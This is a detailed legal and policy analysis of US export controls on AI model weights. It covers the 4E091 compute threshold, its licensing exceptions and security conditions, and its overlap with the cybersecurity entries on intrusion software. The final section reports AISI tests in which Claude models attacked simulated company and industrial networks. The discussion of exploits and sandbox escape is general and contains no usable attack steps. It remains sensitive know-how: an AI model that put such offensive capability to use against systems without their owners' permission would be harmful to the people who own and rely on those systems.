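It is uncertain whether any open model had passed 10^26 operations. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it used all of them on every token, it would have reached the threshold after about 6 trillion tokens of training. If it is a mixture-of-experts model, it would have needed far more tokens, so its size alone doesn't show whether it passed the threshold.

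The effect on Note 2 is just as hard to predict. If matching Kimi K3 took 3 × 10^26 operations by the best published methods, Note 2 could have released many closed American models from the entry. If it took only 8 × 10^25, Note 2 would have released none, not even those weaker than K3. A strong open model would therefore have left its closed rivals controlled if it took little compute to reproduce.

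Note 2 treated American and foreign publications alike, so a Chinese company could have loosened US controls on American models by releasing its own. Chinese companies may not keep releasing theirs. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai possible curbs on overseas access to top models, up to barring their public release. China later announced draft export controls. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models and nobody replaced them, the Note 2 figure would have stopped rising while closed models kept improving.

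US officials also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* finds the allegation technically weak because of the timing. Even if true, the allegation would have made no difference under 4E091. Exporters had to count synthetic data only for models that the entry might cover, and it did not cover published models, however their developers trained them.

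### Before and after publication

Khawam, writing in *Lawfare* in September 2026, argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. For the weights themselves, the obvious chokepoint is before publication, when the developer still knows where the copies are and the government can attach conditions to each transfer. 4E091 applied at this point, but only to developers that chose to keep their weights closed.

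Controls on the weights are largely useless after publication. Just Security points out that no ban can recall Kimi K3's weights from the servers of people who have already downloaded them. Safeguards do not solve the problem either, because users can bypass them, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns.

Hedlin notes that some open-weight models need specialized hardware, while others can run on a personal device. Restricting chips could therefore still limit how widely a foreign government runs a large model like Kimi K3, but would not stop someone from running a small model on a laptop. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that removed 4E091 and restricted chip exports. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to data centers if they know the data centers will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered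 in China or other arms-embargoed countries, whether for training models or for running them.

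## Finding the license requirement: destinations, exceptions and foreign-made models

Section 742.6(a)(13) of the EAR required a license to export or reexport 4E091 model weights to any country, including close allies, or to transfer them within a foreign country, for example from one Japanese company to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted a worldwide requirement so that it could attach security conditions even to low-risk transfers. It waived the license for most transfers an American developer was likely to make, as long as the developer met those conditions.

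### License Exception AIA

The waiver, License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) in section 740.27, was the only license exception BIS offered for 4E091. The entry ruled out two exceptions that exporters use for many other kinds of technology, and it did not list License Exception ACE, which covers certain cybersecurity items.

To qualify for AIA, the recipient or its ultimate parent company had to be headquartered in a partner destination: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom or the United States. The recipient could then keep the weights in any country except Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. An American company could therefore use AIA to send weights to its own data center in Kenya,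 but not to a Kenyan company in London.

BIS said it chose the partner destinations because their governments had taken measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and because firms there were likely to use advanced models in ways that served the shared interests of the United States and its allies. The list included ten members of the European Union but not the other 17, such as Poland and Portugal.

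AIA involved little paperwork for weights. A company exporting chips under AIA had to get a signed certification from the buyer and, for large orders, send it to BIS. Exporters of weights did not need a certification, but they had to keep records. According to the preamble, they also had to tell the recipient the ECCN, but the regulation puts that duty under a heading that covers only chips and their software and technology.

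### The security conditions

The exporter had to ensure that the recipient would store the weights in a facility that complied with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748. BIS wrote this supplement for data centers seeking "validated end-user" status, which would let them buy large numbers of chips. A facility did not need that status to hold weights under AIA.

Paragraph 14 set the basic standard, which required the facility to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security program for cloud services, along with nine further controls. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS also required that the server core areas have no windows and that the facility have either a guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

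Paragraph 15 covered theft over a network. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used, log how people used the system, and limit how fast data could leave through each interface. If the limit was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow API secured against extraction.

The six-month test is strict. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10^12 bytes. Six months is about 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, so the limit is roughly 125,000 bytes per second, or one megabit per second. A chatbot that sends each user 400 bytes of text per second would reach that limit with just over 300 simultaneous users. Almost any commercial service would therefore have needed the secured API.

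Paragraph 18 required the operator to vet everyone with access to the data center and to run a program to detect insider threats. The operator was supposed to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country. People who had worked for private companies based there needed extra vetting.

BIS delayed these three paragraphs until 15 January 2026, eight months after the compliance date for the rest of the rule. Between those dates, exporters could apparently have used AIA without meeting their requirements.

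It is less clear whether the conditions applied inside partner destinations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes them as conditions for places that pose heightened risks, which matches BIS's own summary of its strategy. But the regulation authorizes exports of weights only in section 740.27(a)(3), which requires compliant storage and does not distinguish partner destinations such as Germany from others such as India. Perkins Coie read the exception as requiring compliant storage everywhere, and a cautious exporter would have done the same.

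### Applying for a license

An exporter who could not use License Exception AIA had to apply for a license. BIS would generally have issued a license valid for four years, compared with one year for advanced chips. BIS gave three different accounts of how it would decide applications.

In one passage of the preamble, BIS said it would apply a presumption of denial to "every license application" for these weights. On the next page it limited that presumption to destinations outside the partner list and promised a presumption of approval for partner destinations. The regulation itself, section 742.6(b)(14), looks at headquarters instead of destination. It sets a presumption of denial for any end user with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the partner destinations, and it contains no presumption of approval at all. (The first passage also cites the wrong paragraph of the regulations.)

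| Who would hold the weights, and where | Preamble, first passage | Preamble, second passage | Section 742.6(b)(14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company in Germany | Denial | Approval | No presumption |
| American company in India | Denial | Denial | No presumption |
| American company in China | Denial | Denial | No presumption |
| Indian company in Germany | Denial | Approval | Denial |
| Indian company in India | Denial | Denial | Denial |

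The regulation governs, and Perkins Coie described the policy in the regulation's terms. Read literally, though, the regulation has an odd result for China. An American company could not use AIA to keep weights on its own server there, but if it applied for a license, section 742.6(b)(14) set no presumption of denial, though BIS would very likely have refused the application anyway.

### Employees

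Section 742.6(a)(13) exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies based in partner destinations, and deemed reexports, the equivalent releases to foreign staff in other countries. The exemption depended on the employer and covered staff of almost any nationality. It waived only the regional stability requirement, so a lab still had to check the anti-terrorism controls for Iranian, Syrian and North Korean staff.

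BIS described the exemption in the preamble as covering "persons employed by" these companies. The regulation was narrower, and a visiting researcher or short-term contractor might not have qualified.

The exemption was also less strict than paragraph 18. A former Chinese government employee could have joined an American lab and worked with the weights in California without a license, but the same work history would have barred them from unescorted access to a data center in Germany that held a copy.

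### Models trained abroad

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that had never been in the United States, by adding a foreign direct product rule for weights in section 734.9(l). Foreign direct product rules extend US jurisdiction to items made abroad with specified US technology or equipment. Under this one, if a developer trained a 4E091 model abroad on chips or servers subject to the EAR, the weights were subject to the EAR too.

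BIS extended the license requirement to some foreign-made models by adapting older rules for manufactured goods. Those rules cover goods from a foreign factory if a major component of the factory is a product of US technology. For model weights, BIS treated the data center as the factory and its chips as the major components.

BIS argued that a model made abroad with US technology is as dangerous as one made in America. It also said that training a model on this scale required advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. The rule would therefore have covered most foreign models above the threshold, unless their developers published the weights. A developer could not have avoided the rule by fine-tuning the model later on uncontrolled hardware.

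Foreign-made weights under US jurisdiction did not always need a license. BIS said that they would have the same license requirements and review policy as American weights, so a foreign developer could use License Exception AIA if it qualified. But section 734.9(l) refers to the review policy for chips, which relies on national quotas of computing power. Such quotas make no sense for weights, so the cross-reference was probably a mistake.

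The rule would have been hard to enforce against the countries BIS was most worried about. For example, a Chinese company that trained a closed model in China on these chips would have needed a US license to give a copy to another Chinese company, but BIS would have had little chance of finding out.

### Cloud providers and red flag 28

When a cloud provider in Virginia trains a model and gives the weights to a customer in Texas, there is no export because the weights stay in the country. BIS worried about what would happen to the weights next if the customer had a foreign parent. It addressed this with a red flag, a warning sign that an exporter should look into before going ahead.

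Red flag 28 applied to anyone who provided computing services to help train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the partner destinations. BIS saw a substantial risk that the weights would be exported without a license and warned that the provider could then have aided and abetted a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

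The provider had to ask questions but could still take the job. Rules for data centers abroad were stricter. A company that bought chips under AIA had to certify that, unless BIS gave permission, it would not rent them to customers from outside the partner destinations for training 4E091 models.

### Four transfers

Suppose that BIS had enforced the rule and that the security conditions were already in force.

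If an American lab copies its model to its own server in Germany, the transfer is an export and needs a license or an exception. The lab is based in the United States and Germany is not an excluded country, so License Exception AIA applies if the German facility meets paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. If the facility does not meet them, the safe course is to apply for a license. The lab could cite the preamble's presumption of approval, but the regulation itself does not provide for one.

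Suppose the same lab copies the model to its own server in India. AIA applies again, and here the security conditions clearly apply too. If the lab rents space from an Indian data center company, it also has to consider whether that company's staff could access the weights, because the company could not receive them under AIA. If the lab wants to give a copy to an Indian bank, it needs a license, and its application faces a presumption of denial however secure the bank's servers are.

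If the American subsidiary of an Abu Dhabi company trains a model on a US cloud, neither the training nor the delivery of the weights to the subsidiary's Texas office needs a license. Under red flag 28, the cloud provider must ask about export plans. The subsidiary could not use AIA to send the weights to its parent, and BIS would review a license application with a presumption of denial.

The rule is less clear on whether the subsidiary could use AIA for its own server in Germany. Section 740.27(a)(3) covers entities "headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered," in a partner destination. A subsidiary with its head office in Texas arguably meets the first half of that test. But BIS said in the preamble that AIA was not available to a company with an ultimate parent outside the partner destinations, and it almost certainly intended that result. The wording of the employee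 exemption raises the same question for the subsidiary's foreign staff in Texas.

If a French lab trains a model in France on chips that are subject to the EAR, the weights are also subject to the EAR once the model meets the description in 4E091. The lab needs no license to keep the weights in France or to let its permanent employees in Paris work with them, and it can use License Exception AIA to copy them to its own secure server in Brazil. But it needs a US license to sell a copy to a Brazilian bank, and the application faces a presumption of denial, even though neither company is American and the weights have never been in the United States. The lab could avoid these restrictions by publishing the weights.

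### Access through applications and APIs

None of these rules stopped the Indian or Brazilian bank from using the model through an application or an API. BIS left that use unrestricted so that the benefits could spread without the weights. But a bank without its own copy would have to send its data to the developer's servers and rely on the developer to keep the service running.

Paragraph 7 of supplement no. 10 allowed validated data centers to offer API access and to rent out chips for running models. BIS said it would prohibit this only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States, so the rule would not cause foreign data centers to lose this business to American ones. The question of whether access can itself be an export came up again in June 2026, when Commerce imposed a license requirement on two Anthropic models.

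### Objections to the licensing scheme

BIS had received 67 public comments by 16 May 2025 (Federal Register docket, 2025). By then it had announced that it would rescind the rule, so the reasoning it published in January is the best guide to how it would have answered critics.

In its comment, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that American AI companies need their models to spread around the world because worldwide usage data is critical for research and development. It cited the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was not secure. BIS had already accepted part of this argument in January, when it wrote that the world could not get the full benefit of advanced AI unless vetted foreign companies could obtain large numbers of chips or the models themselves. It responded by requiring licenses for the riskiest transfers and leaving API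 access open.

BIS had the stronger argument on weights, because a developer collects usage data when customers send requests to its servers, and a customer with its own copy of the weights doesn't have to share any. The objection is stronger against the limits on chips, because a developer needs chips near its customers to serve them quickly.

Companies also had to cope with the rule's complexity. Perkins Coie told clients it contained "arguably the most complex export controls and license exceptions" BIS had ever issued. BIS delayed compliance until 15 May 2025 so that companies could study the rule and comment on it, and allowed longer for the security conditions. More time would not have resolved the contradictions in the text, such as its three accounts of the review policy. BIS estimated that the whole rule, including the chip controls, would lead to only about 800 additional submissions.

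The diplomatic objection, which the Trump administration adopted, was that the rule ranked friendly countries below the partners. According to the May 2025 announcement, as quoted by Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export control risks, the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". For example, a Polish company could not have received weights that a German competitor could get under AIA, even though both countries are in the EU and NATO.

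BIS had defended the ranking in January as a judgment about the risk of diversion. It also stressed that the scheme was flexible, because companies elsewhere could earn validated status and governments could give security assurances in return for a larger allowance of chips. This is a reasonable defense of the controls on chips but not of those on weights, because a government's assurances did not make its companies eligible for AIA or remove the presumption of denial. An Indian company with validated status could have bought far more chips, but paragraph 8 of the supplement would still have barred it from storing a 4E091 model in an Indian data center that it both owned and operated.

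## How the entry would have sat beside the cybersecurity entries

Under 4E091, a model's classification depended on how much computing power was used to train it, regardless of what it could do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already controlled hacking tools under older entries, which cover equipment, software and technology according to purpose. An exporter with a closed model that was good at attacking computer systems would have had to check both 4E091 and the older entries.

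### Where the cybersecurity entries came from

The cybersecurity entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. In 2013 the members added tools for "intrusion software", roughly code that breaks into a computer or spies on it. BIS proposed US rules to match in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said the entries covered more than intended, and many warned that a control on the know-how for writing intrusion software could severely hamper legitimate security research.

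The US government dropped the proposal and went back to renegotiate. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members published narrower text, with exclusions for people who report or repair security flaws and for ordinary software updates. *Information Security Controls* (2021), an interim final rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued that October, brought this text into US law. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, and BIS revised the accompanying license exception that May (Federal Register, 2022).

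The control text doesn't mention AI models. Exporters have to apply wording that the negotiators presumably chose with human-written tools in mind.

### What counts as intrusion software

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines intrusion software in two parts. First, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't affect the rest of the computer. Second, it must either take or change data, or alter a program's normal execution so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost equipment.

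An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a system. One that escapes a browser's sandbox and runs the attacker's commands meets both parts of the definition. A program that overwhelms a website with traffic probably doesn't, because it neither takes or changes data nor redirects a program. A phishing email isn't software, even if a model writes it. Much of what people call AI-assisted hacking therefore falls outside these entries.

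### What the entries control

BIS does not control intrusion software itself. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), even an unpublished exploit is EAR99, the classification for items that fit no entry. The entries cover the tools and know-how behind it:

- 4A005 covers systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software.
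- 4D004 covers software for the same purposes.
- 4E001.a covers technology for developing, producing or using 4A005 equipment or 4D004 software, along with many other computer items.
- 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software.

Generation means creating the intrusion software, delivery means getting it onto the target, and command and control means directing it once it is there. (A related paragraph, 4D001.a, covers software for developing or producing the tools.)

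A typical 4D004 product is a penetration testing platform, which security firms use to attack a client's network, with permission, to find its weak points. The entry does not cover scanners that find flaws without exploiting them, or testing tools that make no attempt to avoid detection.

In its FAQs, BIS treats code that meets the definition of intrusion software as uncontrolled, even if the code can also generate or deliver more intrusion software. Suppose someone builds a program that contains a small AI model, hides from antivirus products, spreads across a network and writes a new exploit for each machine. Oddly, on BIS's interpretation, this program would apparently be EAR99, while the console an attacker uses to launch it could fall under 4D004. A military version might instead fall under the State Department's arms export rules, which take precedence over the EAR.

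### Relief for people who fix flaws

Under Note 1 to 4E001, the technology controls in 4E001.a and 4E001.c do not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response." Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to people responsible for getting it fixed, or analyzing it with them. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with people responsible for dealing with it. BIS's examples of such people include network administrators, emergency response teams, software developers and the organizers of bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

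For example, a researcher in Boston who finds a flaw in a German company's software can send the company an exploit and an explanation of how it works, because the exploit was never controlled and the note exempts the explanation.

The relief depends on the recipient's job and the purpose of the exchange. If the researcher sends the same explanation to a colleague who only studies such flaws, the note doesn't apply. Commenters complained about this in 2021, because researchers often share information unrelated to any particular repair. BIS refused to widen the definitions, replying that much of what worried them, such as describing attackers' tactics or naming vulnerable products, was already outside the controls. That answers part of the complaint, but it doesn't help researchers who want to exchange detailed methods for building exploits before publishing them.

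Note 1 covers only technology. Someone who wants to send an incident response team a 4D004 tool needs a license exception.

### License Exception ACE

That exception is usually License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), in section 740.22. BIS created it so that the new controls would not impede legitimate security work. The current text, in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, permits exports to most of the world but excludes four situations:

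- The destination is in Country Group E:1 or E:2, which BIS uses for state sponsors of terrorism and countries under a unilateral US embargo.
- The recipient is a government body of a country in any of Country Groups D:1 to D:5, or someone acting for one. These groups cover concerns about national security, weapons proliferation and arms embargoes. BIS makes small exceptions for police, courts and national incident response teams in some friendly countries.
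- The recipient is a private person or company in a D:1 or D:5 country, such as China. This restriction doesn't apply to US subsidiaries, financial firms, insurers or civil health institutions, to vulnerability disclosure and incident response, or to deemed exports.
- The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

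The last restriction applies even when the recipient is in a closely allied country. An exporter can't avoid it by ignoring warning signs, because the EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from willful avoidance of the facts.

BIS excludes financial firms from its definition of a government end user for License Exception ACE, so even a state-owned Chinese bank could apparently receive a penetration testing platform under the exception. The exporter would still have to check for signs of misuse and for other restrictions on that bank.

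Exporters don't have to submit anything to BIS to use ACE. In 2021 BIS estimated that the new controls would lead to only 170 additional license applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate because the rule was so complex, but nobody gave BIS a better figure.

### How 4E091 differed

In the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security printed 4E091 directly after 4E001. Both entries covered computer technology, but exporters would have applied them very differently. Training a model to refuse every request for help with hacking would not have removed it from 4E091, because refusals don't reduce the number of operations used to train it. A small model would not have fallen under 4E091 just because its developer had trained it to write exploits.

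BIS controlled 4E091 for regional stability, whereas it controls the cybersecurity entries mainly for national security. The national security control falls under a column of the Country Chart that requires a license for nearly every country except Canada. The regional stability control on 4E091 required one for Canada too. BIS also applied anti-terrorism controls to both 4E091 and the cybersecurity entries.

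The license exceptions made more practical difference than the reasons for control. BIS ruled out the same two broad exceptions for 4D004 software as for 4E091 weights, so most exporters would have relied on ACE for the tools and AIA for the weights. ACE depends mainly on who the recipient is and what it is likely to do, while AIA depended on where the recipient was headquartered and how secure the building was where it would keep the weights.

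The two sets of rules could treat the same recipient very differently. An American company could send an Indian bank an attack platform under ACE, with no conditions on how the bank stored the software. Sending the same bank the weights of a 4E091 model would have required a license, with a presumption of denial. A Taiwanese ministry generally could not receive the platform under ACE, because Taiwan was in Country Group D:3 when BIS created the exception. But it could apparently have received the weights under AIA if its facility was secure enough, because Taiwan was a partner destination.

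Treating the bank this way has some logic. A testing platform has a limited set of functions, and firms worldwide use such products daily. The weights of a leading model have many more uses, including some that worried BIS more than hacking. Even so, it's hard to see why a foreign bank should have to keep a general model in a guarded, windowless room when it can keep a purpose-built attack tool on an ordinary server.

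The two sets of rules were closer on foreign employees in the United States. Under ACE, a security firm can generally share 4E001.c technology with a Chinese employee who isn't acting for the Chinese government. A lab could have shared 4E091 weights with a permanent Chinese employee under the exemption for deemed exports.

BIS included no exemption for vulnerability disclosure or incident response in 4E091. If Poland's national incident response team had wanted a copy of a closed model to search government systems for flaws, the developer would have needed a license, because Poland wasn't a partner destination. The same team could receive a 4D004 tool without one under License Exception ACE.

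This omission probably had only a limited effect, because people who fix flaws usually need to exchange findings, and 4E091 did not restrict those. If an American developer had used its model to find a flaw in a Polish company's software, it could have sent the company the details under Note 1 to 4E001. The Polish team could also have used the model through an API. The team would have had a real problem only if its data was too sensitive to send to the developer's servers.

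### Whether a general model fits the older entries

It is debatable whether the cybersecurity entries can cover the weights of a general model. On the broad reading, a model that writes working exploits gained that ability during development, so it could be "specially designed" for generating intrusion software under 4D004. Its weights could also be technology for developing such software under 4E001.c, since BIS's definition of technology covers information in almost any form, including formulae, tables and "models". On the narrow reading, the weights aren't software, because BIS defines software as programs and a program as a sequence of instructions, while a file of weights contains only numbers. Even if weights count as software, they are specially designed only if they have properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function. BIS illustrates this test with a garage door opener,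 which could send an electrical signal to an explosive charge but isn't specially designed to do so. A model that can write exploits because it can write almost any kind of code is similar. BIS also releases software from the definition if records from the time of development show that its maker developed it for general purposes. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that before June 2026 Commerce had not treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, which gives the narrow reading some further support. The narrow reading seems better for most general models, but it is weaker if the developer deliberately trained the model to write exploits and advertised the result.

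### Four items under both sets of rules

The table assumes that BIS had enforced 4E091 and that the narrow reading is correct.

| Item | 4E091 | Cybersecurity entries |
|---|---|---|
| General closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Applies, unless the Note 2 figure is above 2 × 10^26 | Probably do not apply |
| Small closed model tuned only to write exploits | Usually does not apply | 4D004 or 4E001.c probably applies |
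| Open-weight model | Does not apply | Do not apply |
| Commercial attack platform with a model inside | Applies to the model if the exporter ships closed weights that meet the threshold | 4D004 applies to the platform, unless an encryption entry takes its place |

The small exploit-writing model is the AI model that most clearly fits the older entries. 4D004 covers software "modified" for generating intrusion software, so it can apply even if the developer started with a general model. If the developer exports the weights together with the code that runs them, the package looks like 4D004 software. If the developer exports only the weights, it could argue that they aren't a program, but then they look like 4E001.c technology. If the model writes only attacks that fall outside the definition of intrusion software, such as programs that flood websites, neither 4D004 nor 4E001.c applies.

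Such a model could also have fallen under 4E091 through the rule on synthetic data. Suppose a developer trained a small model from scratch with 10^24 operations, 15 percent of which involved unpublished exploits written by a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The developer would have had to add the closed model's training operations to the count, bringing the small model's total to more than 2.01 × 10^26. The same model trained on exploits written by people would have stayed far below the threshold.

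Published material is exempt from both sets of rules, so neither covers an open-weight model, even if its only purpose is to write exploits. If a company downloads an open model, tunes it to write exploits and keeps the result private, the private version would probably fall under 4D004 or 4E001.c, but not under 4E091 if the additional training was within the limit for derived models.

If the attack platform sends requests to a model on a server in the United States, the customer receives the platform but no weights, and 4E091 isn't relevant. If the customer needs to run everything on its own network, the company has to ship the weights too. If the model is closed and above the threshold, both 4D004 and 4E091 could then apply to a single delivery.

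### Which entry comes first

BIS set no order of precedence between the entries. It uses an entry's "Related Controls" line to point exporters to other rules that may cover an item, but in the January 2025 text that line is "N/A" for both 4E001 and 4E091.

BIS had been more careful about overlaps in 2021. Many penetration testing platforms encrypt data or crack passwords, so they were already under 5D002, an entry for encryption software. BIS added a note that keeps such products there as long as the encryption works. Another note gives priority to the entries on secret listening devices. BIS explained that when several controls fit such a device, the one with the strictest license requirements applies.

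The encryption note could have created an easy way around ACE, because 5D002 products have their own license exception. A company could have added encryption to an attack tool and exported it under that exception, even if it knew the customer planned to break into other people's systems. BIS closed this gap in May 2022 by adding the same ban on unauthorized use to the encryption exception.

The January 2025 rule addressed one overlap between AI and hacking tools, but only for hardware. A 4A005 system falls under paragraph 4A005.z.1 if it contains computing hardware powerful enough to meet the limits for advanced AI chips. BIS applied the worldwide license requirement for chips to that paragraph and listed both ACE and AIA as possible exceptions. It wrote no similar provision for attack software that contains controlled weights.

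The general order of review for the Commerce Control List, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774*, starts with the US Munitions List, because an item on that list is not subject to the EAR. Checking that list first could settle the matter for a military cyber weapon, but it wouldn't help an exporter choose between 4D004 and 4E091.

The safe course would have been to satisfy both entries. The stricter control, the one on the weights, would then have determined whether the whole product could be exported to the Indian bank. BIS chose the same result for listening devices. The company could have avoided the problem by removing the weights from the product and running the model in Virginia.

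### Where neither set applies

The largest group of models outside both sets of rules would have been general closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If the narrow reading is right, such a model could be excellent at finding and exploiting flaws and still not fall under any of the entries.

Both sets of rules also leave remote use uncontrolled, consistent with BIS's traditional view that the EAR do not restrict remote use of software that stays on a US server. In its FAQs, BIS applies that view to a security professional who uses such a server to attack foreign clients' networks at their request. Elsewhere it says that the EAR do not control services, so they cover hacking only if someone also exports controlled hardware, software or technical data.

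A hosted model's answers are harder to classify. If the model writes an exploit for a user in Paris, the code is EAR99. If it also explains an unpublished method for building the exploit, the explanation might be 4E001.c technology, and sending it to France might be an export. ACE would usually cover a private user in France, but often not one in China. BIS last revised its FAQs nine months before the release of ChatGPT, and their examples concern information that people share with one another.

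## Which cyber-capable models the threshold would have caught

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never applied the 10^26 threshold to a real export, but later evidence gives some idea of how well it would have worked. Outside testers have measured how well several closed models can attack computer networks. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is harder to find out because developers usually keep it secret.

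### What BIS assumed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It relied on research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the amount of compute. Researchers disagreed about whether extra compute should go into more parameters or more data, but BIS saw a general consensus that more compute makes a better model "given a fixed model architecture".

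The condition that the architecture stays fixed matters a lot, because developers change it from one generation to the next, along with the data and the training methods. Two models trained a year apart with the same number of operations can therefore differ greatly in ability.

BIS was also writing about performance in general and cited no evidence linking compute to hacking ability in particular. Hacking ability probably rises with compute, since breaking into a network takes programming, planning and persistence, but a developer can also train a model specifically for security work.

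BIS's forecast, that models trained with 10^26 operations would make dangerous activities significantly easier, was more specific than its premise.

### Which models passed 10^26

In January 2025, BIS described models trained with 10^26 operations as the "next generation", which suggests that few developers, if any, had released one. xAI released Grok 3 the following month. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated from public information that training took between 4 and 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 3 and about 5 × 10^26 for its successor, Grok 4. Both estimates are far enough above the threshold that a moderate error wouldn't put either model below it.

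Estimates for the leading models of late 2026 are much less certain. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov explains an earlier guess that Anthropic first trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. The guess depended on the number of chips, the price Anthropic charges and the number format. Chips typically perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two even if the number of chips and the training time are known exactly.

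Nesov revised the guess after Anthropic published new information in December 2026. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, which cited an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

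Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point in a post described in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. According to backslashN, McCandlish also said that the figures include post-training. They are therefore roughly comparable with a count under 4E091, which covered all stages of training.

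Anthropic's statement leaves out a lot that an exporter would have needed to know:

- It doesn't identify the models that were below the threshold. Nesov's reading is that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably were, that Opus 5.0 possibly was, and that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, may well have been above it.
- "Advanced the frontier" refers to capabilities in general, so the statement doesn't establish that a model below the threshold ever led the field in hacking.
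- It is unclear whether the figures include the operations a model uses to write its answers during reinforcement learning, which probably counted under 4E091.

### Whether synthetic data would have brought them back

The rule on synthetic data might still have brought some Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations under the entry, if more than ten percent of their training involved output from a larger unpublished model.

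Suppose Anthropic trained an Opus model with 5 × 10^25 operations and a Mythos model with 3 × 10^26. If Mythos output was involved in 11 percent of the Opus training, the Opus total would be at least 3.5 × 10^26. At 9 percent, the total would remain 5 × 10^25.

If the Opus model used 500 billion parameters on each token, it would have to train on about 1.7 trillion tokens from Mythos to reach ten percent. A brief final stage of imitating the larger model would fall far short of that, but a long stage of further pre-training on its output might reach it. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 came partly from such a process.

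Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much of its training data comes from its own larger models, so the rule could have covered several Opus models or none. Anthropic would have known which if it kept track of where its training data came from.

### The April 2026 hacking tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed measurements of AI models' hacking ability. When it began testing models in 2023, it mainly asked them questions. It later added capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, and then "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps.

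Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level challenges. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025, and two years before the Mythos tests, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks.

The main range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16.

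AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. 4E091 counted only training compute, so it would not have captured this source of ability. Processing 100 million tokens with a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token takes about 10^20 operations, a millionth of the threshold. Training such a model takes a huge cluster, but someone who steals the weights can run many attacks on far less hardware. This supports BIS's decision to focus on weights, even if its threshold had faults.

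The network in this test was an easy target because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say how it would do against good defenses. The model also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

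That limit lasted about a month. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. No model had completed it before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

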